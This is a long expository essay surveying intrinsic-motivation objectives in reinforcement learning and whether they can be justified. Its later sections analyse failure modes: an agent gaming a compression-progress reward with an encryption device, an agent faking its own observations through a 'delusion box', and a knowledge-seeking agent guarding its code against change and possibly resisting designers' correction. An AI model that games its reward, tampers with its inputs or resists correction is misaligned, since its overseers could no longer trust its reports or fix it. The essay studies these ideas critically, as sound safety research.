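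In the four rooms, the corresponding task gives 1 point for each step the agent spends in the cupboard. An agent that seeks only one-step empowerment will stay in the hall, where its empowerment is 2 bits, and never earn a point. Defenders can reply that empowerment is a motive for the time before a task arrives, and that the agent should pursue the task once it has one. If the doors work, the agent loses only the few steps it takes to walk to the cupboard.

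The reply works only if the agent drops the old motive. Suppose the designer instead adds the two rewards together, giving $\lambda$ points per bit of empowerment. The agent then gets $2\lambda$ per step in the hall and 1 in the cupboard, so it stays in the hall whenever $\lambda$ is above 1/2. The designer could lower $\lambda$ for this task, but that would be the case-by-case tuning that Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

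### A set of skills

An agent can also prepare by learning a set of behaviours, as in skill discovery. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analysed what this can guarantee when the agent maximises the mutual information between its skills and the states it visits. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, giving later steps less weight if there is discounting.

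Each policy can be described by the share of time the agent spends in each state. Together, the shares that an agent can achieve form a flat-sided shape with corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some such reward. Skill discovery favours policies that are far from the average of the others, and these are always at corners, so every skill it learns is optimal for some task.

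But skill discovery doesn't learn the best policy for every task. Under a regularity condition that excludes certain coincidences of distance, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states. With ten states and four actions, the shape could have up to $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ corners, and skill discovery would find at most ten.

Consider an agent that can move between a red room and a blue room through a corridor. Suppose it has three basic policies:

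| Policy | Time in red room | Time in blue room | Time in corridor | Divergence from the average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly red | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 bits |
| Mostly blue | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.90 bits |
| Back and forth | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.06 bits |

Skill discovery learns the first two policies and gives the third a probability of zero because it is too close to their average. If a later task gives 1 point for each step spent in the corridor, the learned skills earn 0.1 points per step, while the third policy would have earned 0.2.

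Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a positive result. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of states from which the agent starts adapting to a new task, and $\rho'$ the distribution it adopts once it knows the reward $r$. Its regret is the reward it misses by not behaving optimally. Then

$$\min_\rho \max_r \min_{\rho'} \left[\mathrm{regret}(\rho', r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)\right] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

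where $Z$ is the skill. The divergence stands for the cost of changing behaviour. The starting point that does best against the worst possible reward is the average of the learned skills, which the agent can produce by picking a skill at random. In the example, this average is 45 per cent red, 45 per cent blue and 10 per cent corridor, and no policy is more than 0.9 bits away from it.

The guarantee covers every reward that depends on the state, but only for an idealised kind of learning in which the agent adjusts its distribution of states directly. A real program adjusts the settings of its policy and must find out which states result. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic" and point out that adjusting the distribution of states would probably require more exploration.

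### Tests on small grids

Experiments can show how well these drives prepare an agent that must learn about its world as it acts. Mantiuk and colleagues, whose curious agent had trouble with slippery ice, compared novelty, information gain and empowerment on a grid that also contained walls and deadly lava. The agent began in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap to reach the rest of the grid.

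In the simpler version, the agent knew its position and direction and counted the results of its actions. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information discovered the most states but often slid from the ice into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never left its starting state, so it never died but learned almost nothing useful for a later task. An agent that added the two rewards explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

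Mantiuk and colleagues then used DreamerV3, a program that learns a compact model of its environment from images and trains inside that model. They trained it with intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid, each either dangerous or harmless and either predictable or random. Afterwards they tested it in new layouts with only a task reward.

Novelty and information gain prepared the agent better for later tasks in predictable grids, while empowerment prepared it better in random ones. In the random grids, the information-seeking agent got stuck observing walls that moved unpredictably, while the empowerment-seeking agent kept moving to maintain its influence. In predictable grids, the empowerment-seeking agent tended to stay in one favorable area.

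Combining information gain with empowerment, by adding or multiplying them, generally worked at least as well as using either alone. This makes sense as a precaution when the designer doesn't know what the later world will be like. Choosing a single drive to suit a known world is also possible, but it uses information about the task to select a motive that was supposed to work without it.

### Twenty-four objectives in one system

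Earlier comparisons covered fewer objectives. A 2021 benchmark, for example, tested eight methods on twelve simulated movement tasks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 objectives, using DreamerV3 and two variants of it. Nine reward curiosity, with measures such as prediction error, disagreement between models and learning progress. Four reward entropy, and eleven reward competence, including skill discovery and several approximations to empowerment.

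They also varied how the agent represents what it sees. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct each observation, NE-Dreamer learns to predict a compressed code for the next one, and R2-Dreamer learns to match a code for the current one. In all three, the intrinsic reward affected the model only by determining what experience the agent collected. The program recorded task rewards during exploration, but they didn't influence where the agent went or what its model learned.

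The main test was how well the agent could perform a task after practising it only inside the learned model.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Steps of exploration | Result without practice in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 25 tasks with simulated bodies, sensed mostly through the joints | 1 million | Many objectives match an agent trained on the task |
| Walker | Stand, walk and run, after exploring in the standing task | 1 million | Curiosity does best, and competence does badly with camera images |
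| Craftax Classic | Gather materials and make tools in a game seen as images | 5 million | The best objective reaches 51% of the task-trained agent's score |
| RoboKitchen | Move kitchen objects with a robot arm | 1 million | No objective solves every task |

Curiosity was the strongest family of objectives, particularly when the program reconstructed its observations. Simple prediction error scored best in Craftax. Many entropy and competence objectives beat random exploration in the movement tasks but gave no benefit in Craftax. Keller and colleagues suspect that competence methods do poorly with images because they rely on approximations to mutual information. They think scores were lower in Craftax partly because many of its tasks require a series of steps, such as gathering materials before making a stone pickaxe.

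The researchers also let the agents practise in the real environment after exploring. In Craftax, the best objective was Never Give Up, which combines novelty within the recent past with novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with this objective scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The latter needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well.

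That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. Including them, the curious agent used about 5.5 million steps to reach the score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million. If exploration saved the same 2.6 million steps on every task, the curious agent would have used fewer steps in total by the end of the second task. The value of exploration therefore depends on how many tasks the agent will get, as in Jin's proof, where the same data can be used for any number of rewards.

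The best combination varied by test. When Walker sensed its own joints, one curiosity method saved the most practice and another gave the highest score for a fixed amount of practice, both with R2-Dreamer. In Craftax, competence objectives did better with the two variants than with DreamerV3. Extra practice inside the model could raise the agent's initial score in Craftax but made the agent worse at learning from new experience.

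There is also reason for caution about curiosity's lead as a family. For one overall ranking, Keller and colleagues used the best four methods in each family. They picked these from nine curiosity methods, but there were only four entropy methods, so they used them all. In a separate comparison across nine settings, an entropy method called Proto-RL gained an average of 25.8 per cent of a task-trained agent's score, slightly more than the 23.8 per cent for Never Give Up.

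The tests also put skill discovery at a disadvantage. The agent used its skills to gather experience, but the policies trained for the later tasks didn't inherit them, so the results show how useful the data were and give little evidence about whether having the skills would have helped. The empowerment objectives used only a one-step horizon, so the results don't show how well a longer one would do.

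Still, the kitchen results are evidence against the claim that these drives prepare an agent for any task. With random network distillation, a curiosity method, the agent opened the microwave every time. But none of the 24 objectives enabled it to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL enabled it to operate the bottom burner, with a success rate of 20 per cent.

### What remains of "any task"

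More data and better models might solve the problem in the kitchen example, but they couldn't make these drives help with every possible task. A task might give a reward only if nobody has ever touched the lever. An agent that seeks information will already have touched it before learning of the task, while an agent that waited in the cupboard can still succeed. Jin's proof avoids this problem by resetting the environment at the start of each episode, so the agent keeps the data it gathered but its changes to the environment don't last.

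The claim that these drives help with any later task holds for collecting data in a finite world that can be restarted, as long as the reward depends only on what the agent records. If the effects of exploration persist, a drive can prepare the agent well only for a particular range of tasks. The designer must have some idea of that range, so part of the arbitrary choice now lies in choosing the task distribution $\mathcal D$.

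This can be a much weaker commitment than choosing a task. Suppose the hall's door locks behind the agent, and the later task will be to see one of the seven views. If the cupboard view has probability $q$ and the other six are equally likely, the hall is a better choice than the cupboard whenever $q$ is below 40 per cent, so a designer can have good reason to prefer the hall while being quite unsure which view the task will require.

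## Are these drives justified by evolution or by the agent itself?

A designer who justifies a drive by its use in later tasks has to assume something about what those tasks will be. Two other defences try to avoid relying on the designer's assumptions. The first is that evolution gave animals curiosity and a liking for control, so these motives have already survived selection that no designer controlled. The second is that the agent's own state determines what it should pursue.

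### Searching for a good reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the origin of rewards as a search problem. They start with a fitness function $F$, which scores an agent's whole life, and a set of environments with a probability $P(E)$ for each. They also fix a learning agent $A$, with all its limits, and a list $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could use. The best reward function is

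$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where $h$ is the history the agent produces as it learns in environment $E$ with reward $r$. The program tries one reward function after another, runs many lives with each, and keeps the one whose agents score highest on fitness.

In one experiment, food and water lay in different corners of a grid. An agent gained fitness on each step when it wasn't hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions, every one that did better than the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and agents that valued water too highly ate too little.

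A year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues used the same method to find a reward for exploring. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a space with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Its model of the world was built on the assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it couldn't use the fact that it had just found a corridor empty.

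Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of two terms:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the bird eats and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards variety because $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
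| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before, while the next worm always appeared somewhere else. The best reward gave variety nearly seven times the weight of food, and birds with this reward ate far more than birds rewarded only for eating.

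The reward for variety makes up for the bird's poor model. By a rough count, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about 8.7 steps per worm, could eat about 1,150 worms in its life, and would need no reward other than eating. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. An agent that fully understood its world would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but any other agent benefits from valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex.

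A short life also limits the agent. In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the start, so the agent had already practised opening them by the time food appeared.

### A justification relative to fitness

The search gives a reason to prefer one reward to another, but the reason depends on the fitness function and the set of environments. Suppose evolution is selecting between a reward for novelty and a reward for familiarity, for agents that start in the cupboard. An agent that stays there finds 5 units of food over its life. One that leaves finds 20 units in safe worlds and dies at once in the others. If fitness is the amount of food eaten, novelty is better whenever more than 25 per cent of the worlds are safe. If fitness is length of life, familiarity is better unless every world is safe.

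The result also depends on the list of candidates. Singh and colleagues included a term for variety because they expected exploration to help the bird. A search over their two terms couldn't have found empowerment, however useful it might have been.

The method's measure of success need not be biological. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the same problem with a designer's objective in place of fitness. Curiosity is then a way to get a limited machine to do what its designer wants, so the designer has still specified a goal.

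An appeal to evolution also gives no special support to motives without a specified goal, because any justification it provides for curiosity applies at least as well to thirst. The method that produced the reward for variety also produced the penalty for thirst, which is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion because it refers to a bodily state. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness.

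### Do organisms act as if they maximise empowerment?

Singh's framework doesn't predict which reward evolution will find. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a candidate. They argued that natural selection gives too little feedback to adapt an organism's behaviour to every possible situation, so evolution may instead have produced a general measure that works in most of them.

Salge and colleagues later stated this as the hypothesis that organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Animals could use a rough substitute instead of computing channel capacities. Salge and colleagues also describe a hypothesis about bodies, that evolution tends to increase an organism's empowerment. Processing information takes energy, so evolution should remove senses that register nothing relevant to what the animal does. Fish that live in permanent darkness,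 for example, don't need highly developed eyes.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, which would explain why animals avoid dying. But a hedgehog hibernates to survive, and while hibernating it has almost no influence over anything for months. Its empowerment may be high over a time horizon that extends into spring, but if biologists can choose a different horizon for each animal, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

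Salge and colleagues say that the evidence for their hypotheses isn't conclusive and that the general versions may not be testable until someone applies them to a specific case. For example, they propose evolving simulated agents for some other objective and checking whether the agents' empowerment rises. Even if it did, selection would favor empowerment only as a stand-in for fitness.

### People choosing what to learn

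In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and was told the answer. In three families, the monster's features determined which food it liked, and the rules differed in difficulty between families. In the fourth, the food was random, so players could not learn to predict it, as in the noisy-television problem.

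After 15 required turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they wished. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test at the end, and told the other 186 only to choose whatever they liked. The table shows how each group divided its free turns.

| Monster family | Told to learn for a test | Told to choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and determines the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
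| Two features vary and one determines the food | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features determine the food together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| The food is random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Among those choosing freely, 52 people (28 per cent) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 (45 per cent) of those expecting a test. So a substantial minority challenged themselves without being told to. Ten and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the players' choices. The best-fitting models included learning progress and the player's recent success rate, which people used to avoid families that were too easy.

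However, an ideal learner seeking progress would have left the random family quickly, and people did not. The group expecting a test spent more time on it than on any other family. They may have assumed that the test would cover it and that it had a rule they hadn't found. Players who chose freely gave it slightly less than a quarter of their turns, about what random choice would produce.

Other work suggests that several motives operate together. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars found that people stayed longer with a source of information when they were learning more from it. When they moved on, both the progress they expected and the novelty of a source's appearance influenced which source they chose next.

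Researchers also disagree about how to calculate learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, prefer a formula that ignores the sign of the change, so that getting worse at something is also a reason to attend to it. They say new experiments are needed to distinguish between the existing versions.

For empowerment, *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of people playing a creative game (Brändle and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people value having diverse options. Turner's POWER would lead to much the same preference, because it also rises with the number of outcomes an agent can choose between.

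### Twenty objectives and nine flies

In October 2026, Kutscher and colleagues compared intrinsic objectives with animals' brain activity as well as their behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Brezovec and colleagues, nine fruit flies walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads fixed. Activity in one small brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

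Kutscher's team built agents with a realistic simulated fly body. Ten times a second, an agent chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. They trained one agent on each of 20 objectives for 50 million decisions, with no other reward. They then put each agent on a simulated ball for nine half-hour sessions. Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned in only one direction.

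For the others, the researchers tried to predict each turn from the agent's internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and separately from its movements during that same period. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| *Diversity is All You Need* (skill discovery) | 82.1% | 74.7% |
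| Never Give Up (novelty) | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Kutscher and colleagues consider skill discovery the best match. The ratio between its two figures is 1.10, the same as for the flies, whereas the ratio for Never Give Up is 0.99. But Never Give Up is closer to the flies on each figure separately, so this part of the ranking depends on whether one compares the ratios or the individual figures.

Variation between individuals also supports skill discovery. Flies differ in how strongly they prefer one direction, and the learned skills matched this variation more closely than the other agents did. Each skill controlled the simulated fly for a whole session, but an untrained agent on the same schedule varied much less, so the schedule alone does not explain the variety.

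To explain this, Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's small brain may support only one fairly fixed way of exploring, while evolution spreads different ways across the population. If so, the objective describes how flies differ from one another, and no individual fly needs it as a motive.

### From behaviour to justification

A match between an objective and an animal's behaviour is only moderate evidence that the animal has that motive, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Agents rewarded for surprise and agents rewarded for avoiding it both learned to stay alive in video games. Brain recordings help distinguish motives, because two agents that move alike may differ in their internal activity. Researchers can still rank only the objectives they have tested, and in the fly experiment they also chose the seven movements.

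If the match were perfect and flies really did seek distinguishable skills, this would show that the motive can work in a small brain and a real body, and that animals with it have survived. That would be useful to an engineer whose robot faces similar conditions, but it wouldn't show that a robot ought to have the motive. The flies' ancestors reproduced in the places where flies live, and an engineer may want a machine that does something else.

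### Objectives that depend on the agent's state

Perhaps the agent can supply its own objective instead. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) starts from the fact that people constantly invent goals. In one experiment it describes, children told to fetch a box of stickers at the end of a spiral on the floor all walked straight to it. When told to play, most followed the spiral. Bruce Masters holds the record for visiting the most pubs, 46,495. Gershman calls such goals essentially arbitrary, although people pursue them efficiently once chosen.

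His model has two levels. At the lower level, the agent has a goal state $g$, receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state, and learns how to get there. At the upper level, it chooses $g$ using a score that depends on both its own internal state and the world. He calls this score a subjective function.

The one he proposes is expected prediction error. Let $V_g(s)$ be the total discounted reward the agent will actually get from state $s$ if it pursues $g$, and let $\hat V_g(s)$ be its own estimate of that total. At each step, the error is

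$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

where $R_g$ is the reward for being at the goal. If the estimate stays fixed while the agent pursues the goal, the intermediate terms cancel and the expected discounted sum of errors is

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

The agent therefore prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent is in the cupboard, every other room is one step away, and neither lamp in the table is lit when it arrives. It doesn't know the lever's rule, so it expects the lever room's lamp to be lit half the time.

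| Goal | Actual value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the blank view in the cupboard | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| See the third lamp in the hall lit | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| See the lamp in the lever room lit | 8.1 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| See one particular picture in the static room | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Gershman's agent goes to the lever, whereas an agent that chose goals by their value would pick the blank view and stay in the cupboard forever. Once Gershman's agent has learned the rule, its estimate of the goal's value rises to the true value, and the goal no longer attracts it.

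The agent doesn't know the actual value, so it has to learn from experience which kinds of goals tend to exceed its expectations. If it knew that lighting the lamp was worth 8.1, it would correct its estimate and the error would disappear. Gershman recognises that the agent must anticipate these errors, and says the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

He also describes a mixture, $\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)U_g$, for agents that should still care about value when they have nothing left to learn. Someone has to set $\alpha$, and in the example the agent goes to the lever if $\alpha$ is below about 0.68 and stays in the cupboard if it is higher.

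### Where the criteria come from

Gershman concedes that within his framework any subjective function is "as 'good' as any other, in the narrow technical sense". He therefore offers five criteria for preferring some to others:

1. The agent should pursue a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
2. It should expand that range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on afterwards.
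3. The upper level should reuse calculations that the lower level already makes.
4. The agent shouldn't be able to satisfy the function by deceiving itself, for instance by making every state rewarding.
5. The function should be robust to design choices, such as whether the description of a state includes hunger.

None of these follows from the agent's own state. Gershman supports broad coverage by saying that general intelligence is thought to require it, but he accepts that specialists can do well in their niches. Reusing calculations is a matter of parsimony. Against self-deception, he points out that a creature that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. This argument appeals to fitness, so here the defence from the agent's own state relies on the defence from evolution.

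The fifth criterion matters most for the question of arbitrary choices. Gershman argues in detail that expected prediction error meets the other four, but he only asserts that it meets this one. In the four rooms, the fifth criterion conflicts with the demand for coverage. An agent that has reached every state outside the static room has covered most of the possible goals if that room's pictures count as one state, but almost none if each picture counts separately.

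Gershman also acknowledges that any two-level model can be rewritten as an ordinary one by adding the agent's internal state to the state of the environment. The two levels save computation and may describe people better, but the agent still chooses its goals by a fixed top-level rule that the designer chose.

### Turning empowerment inward

The goals in Gershman's model are still states of the environment. Zhou and colleagues criticise intrinsic motivation in general for focusing on what lies outside the agent. They argue that an agent that seeks novelty or learning progress may become too well adapted to its present surroundings, and that it develops its knowledge only as far as that helps it earn its reward.

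They propose measuring an agent's control over its own knowledge instead. If $Z$ is its library of skills and concepts, and $\omega$ is a sequence of operations that combine, change or generalise them, then the library's representational empowerment is

$$\max_{p(\omega)} I(Z'; \omega \mid Z)$$

where $Z'$ is the library after the changes. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that maximised its control over a forest might build a fortress suited to that forest. One with high representational empowerment would know about materials and building techniques, which it could also use in a desert.

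This moves the measure inside the agent, but the designer still has to define the operations. If an agent has four operations with four different results, its library is worth 2 bits, and adding four more operations with new results raises this to 3 bits. Assigned tasks also come back in an example from Zhou and colleagues, where the agent learns to play melodies. A new musical pattern becomes a candidate for its library because it helped the agent play a melody that someone else had set.

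## What an agent driven only by curiosity would do

Curiosity led a robot dog to explore a play mat and a simulated bird to find worms, but both were weak agents in small worlds. A stronger agent that could plan years ahead and build machines might satisfy the same drive in very different ways. What it did would depend on its kind of curiosity.

### Science, art and encrypted streams

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, science, art and humour. The journal The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live and reported two of his examples: a robot in a dark room is bored because its view is completely compressible, and a good caricaturist can capture Barack Obama's face in five lines.

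Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, remembers Schmidhuber making a bolder claim, that compression progress is the only goal an AI would need. The live report doesn't mention this, but Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, had already proposed principles by which intelligent agents "function or should function".

Yudkowsky says he objected from the audience that science does help an agent compress its data, but that the agent could do much better by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and later reveals the key.

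Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, so the agent has to store all million bits. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the stream with the key and a short note saying that the stream is a million zeros encrypted with it. That takes about 300 bits, so the record shrinks by about 999,700 bits. (Schmidhuber's formula includes the key in both the old record and the new one, which makes the reward slightly larger.)

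An agent can't save more bits than it has received, unless it forgets things and relearns them. The device therefore achieves 99.97 per cent of the maximum, and it can start again immediately with a new key. Science would rarely do as well, because scientific observations usually contain noise that no law can compress.

The table shows what different agents earn from one stream if they know how the device works but not the key.

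| Objective | While the stream arrives | When the key appears |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, for an agent that can't break the cipher | 1,000,000 bits | 256 bits |
| Compression progress, for an agent that can't break the cipher | 0 bits | About 999,700 bits |
| Information gain about the key, with unlimited computing | 256 bits | 0 bits |
| Progress on a sealed audit that doesn't include the stream | 0 bits | 0 bits |

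The objection defeats compression progress as a goal for any learner too slow to break the cipher. Schmidhuber's theory is about such learners, since he defines interestingness for a "computationally limited" observer. An agent with unlimited computing could try every key, find the right one from the first few hundred bits, and store the stream in about 300 bits from then on. Surprise fails more simply, because ordinary noise is just as rewarding as the encrypted stream. A reward for falling prediction errors is also vulnerable if the stream continues after the key appears, unless the agent loses as much reward when its errors rise again.

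Information gain is much less vulnerable to this problem. The key is the only thing the agent doesn't know, so it can learn at most 256 bits from the stream and the key together. If it treats the choice of key as known randomness, it gains no information. If all its hypotheses are deterministic, it treats each new key as a new fact about the world. But it treats every coin toss the same way, so it would do better to watch coins than to use the cipher.

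Rewarding the agent only for data it finds, and not for data it makes, would conflict with Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity as a desire "to create or discover" regular data. His theory of art depends on the creation of such data. A rule that excluded the device but allowed a symphony would need a definition of worthwhile data, which someone would have to supply.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber still defend the idea in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), now as a way for AI systems to choose their own training material. They call data interesting if more computing is likely to shorten its description further. They prove that, under two standard priors, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with every bit of model complexity explored since the last breakthrough (ignoring a factor that depends on the length of the data). They found the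 same trend when they ran all the short programs in three simple computing systems, including 2.3 billion programs in one system.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber define a stream's description length as the length of the shortest program that can produce it in a given number of steps. By this measure, the encrypted stream is simple from the start, because a 300-bit program that contains the key produces it quickly. Revealing the key therefore doesn't count as a large improvement. But a real agent has to find the program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the ideal, and encryption is designed to prevent that. The agent would see no progress for a long time and then an enormous improvement. If it followed their advice to favour whatever has yielded progress most recently, it would probably return to the device.

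Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an essay on why simple goals are unlikely to produce good outcomes, treats Schmidhuber's proposal as a cautionary lesson. It illustrates the general mistake with an agent that wants people to be happy. While the agent has little power, it may give people more freedom because that makes them a little happier. With enough power, it could make them happy in ways that don't involve freedom. Similarly, a curiosity-driven agent may well do science if it can't build Yudkowsky's device.

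### The delusion box

An agent could also tamper with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program that can change the observation before it reaches the agent.

An agent that receives reward as part of its observations will program the box to show the maximum reward, which is 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

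$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A reward-seeking agent that would otherwise earn 0.5 per step starts cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is a box that lets it alter its own observations. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will feed itself observations in which it has reached the goal, and one rewarded for correct predictions will show itself something predictable.

A knowledge-seeker has no such incentive. Suppose it is in the lever room and programs the box to show a lit lamp whatever happens. Both rules for the lever then predict the same observation, so pulling the lever teaches it nothing. With the box left alone, the same pull gives it 1 bit. More generally, if $W$ is what the agent doesn't know about the world, $O$ is the true observation and $d$ is the program the agent has chosen, then

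$$I(W; d(O)) \le I(W; O)$$

because processing an observation can't add information about the world to it.

Ring and Orseau's argument depends on several assumptions:

- The world is deterministic and computable, and nothing outside the box can read its program.
- The agent has already explored enough to consider the box likely.
- The knowledge-seeker plans with full knowledge of the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.
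- The agent has unlimited computing, so it can foresee what any program will show.

They conclude only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, and they describe their results as statements and arguments, not theorems. The assumption about computing matters most for real machines, because an agent with limited computing power could ask the box for an encrypted stream or distant digits of π and mistake its inability to calculate them for ignorance about the world.

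Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake, though he wasn't certain. Bill Hibbard disagrees in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He proposes that an agent score the state of the world according to its own model, rather than its observations. An agent that wanted the third lamp lit would then gain nothing from seeing a false picture of it, because its model would include the delusion box. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

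Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box then cares only about survival, because its reward is otherwise guaranteed. The knowledge-seeker still has to explore, but it must also stop the world from changing its code, since a modified agent might no longer learn. Ring and Orseau think knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. Their argument concerns whether the agent does what its designers specified, but an agent that guards its own code might also resist designers who wanted to correct it.

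### Danger to the agent

Exploration can destroy an agent in a world where some mistakes can't be undone. Many proofs about learning assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to succeed in any computable world.

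They define success as strong asymptotic optimality. Let $V^\pi_\nu$ be the discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the best possible from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, where $h_{<t}$ is its history before step $t$. This is a modest standard. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

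The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that nothing the agent does can bring the value of its future close to 1. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues compare the second outcome to being in a mental hospital that won't let patients have pens. They call it incapacitation because an advanced agent with normal abilities would have many ways to destroy itself.

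The proof shows that such an agent must try everything over and over:

1. Suppose there is an unmarked door that the agent can always return to, and it stops opening the door after 10 attempts.
2. There is a computable world that matches the real one so far, but in which the 11th attempt brings the maximum reward forever.
3. If the agent never opens the door again, it will never see any difference between the two worlds. In the imagined one, it forgoes the maximum reward every time it passes the door, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
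4. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must open the door infinitely often.

If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent over 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000. A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

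AIXI avoids this outcome because it can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other button never gives a reward, a 25 per cent chance that it gives 1 from the first step, and a 25 per cent chance that it starts giving 1 at some later step. Trying the second button at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the button still gives nothing at step 100, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that it never will. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent might be wrong.

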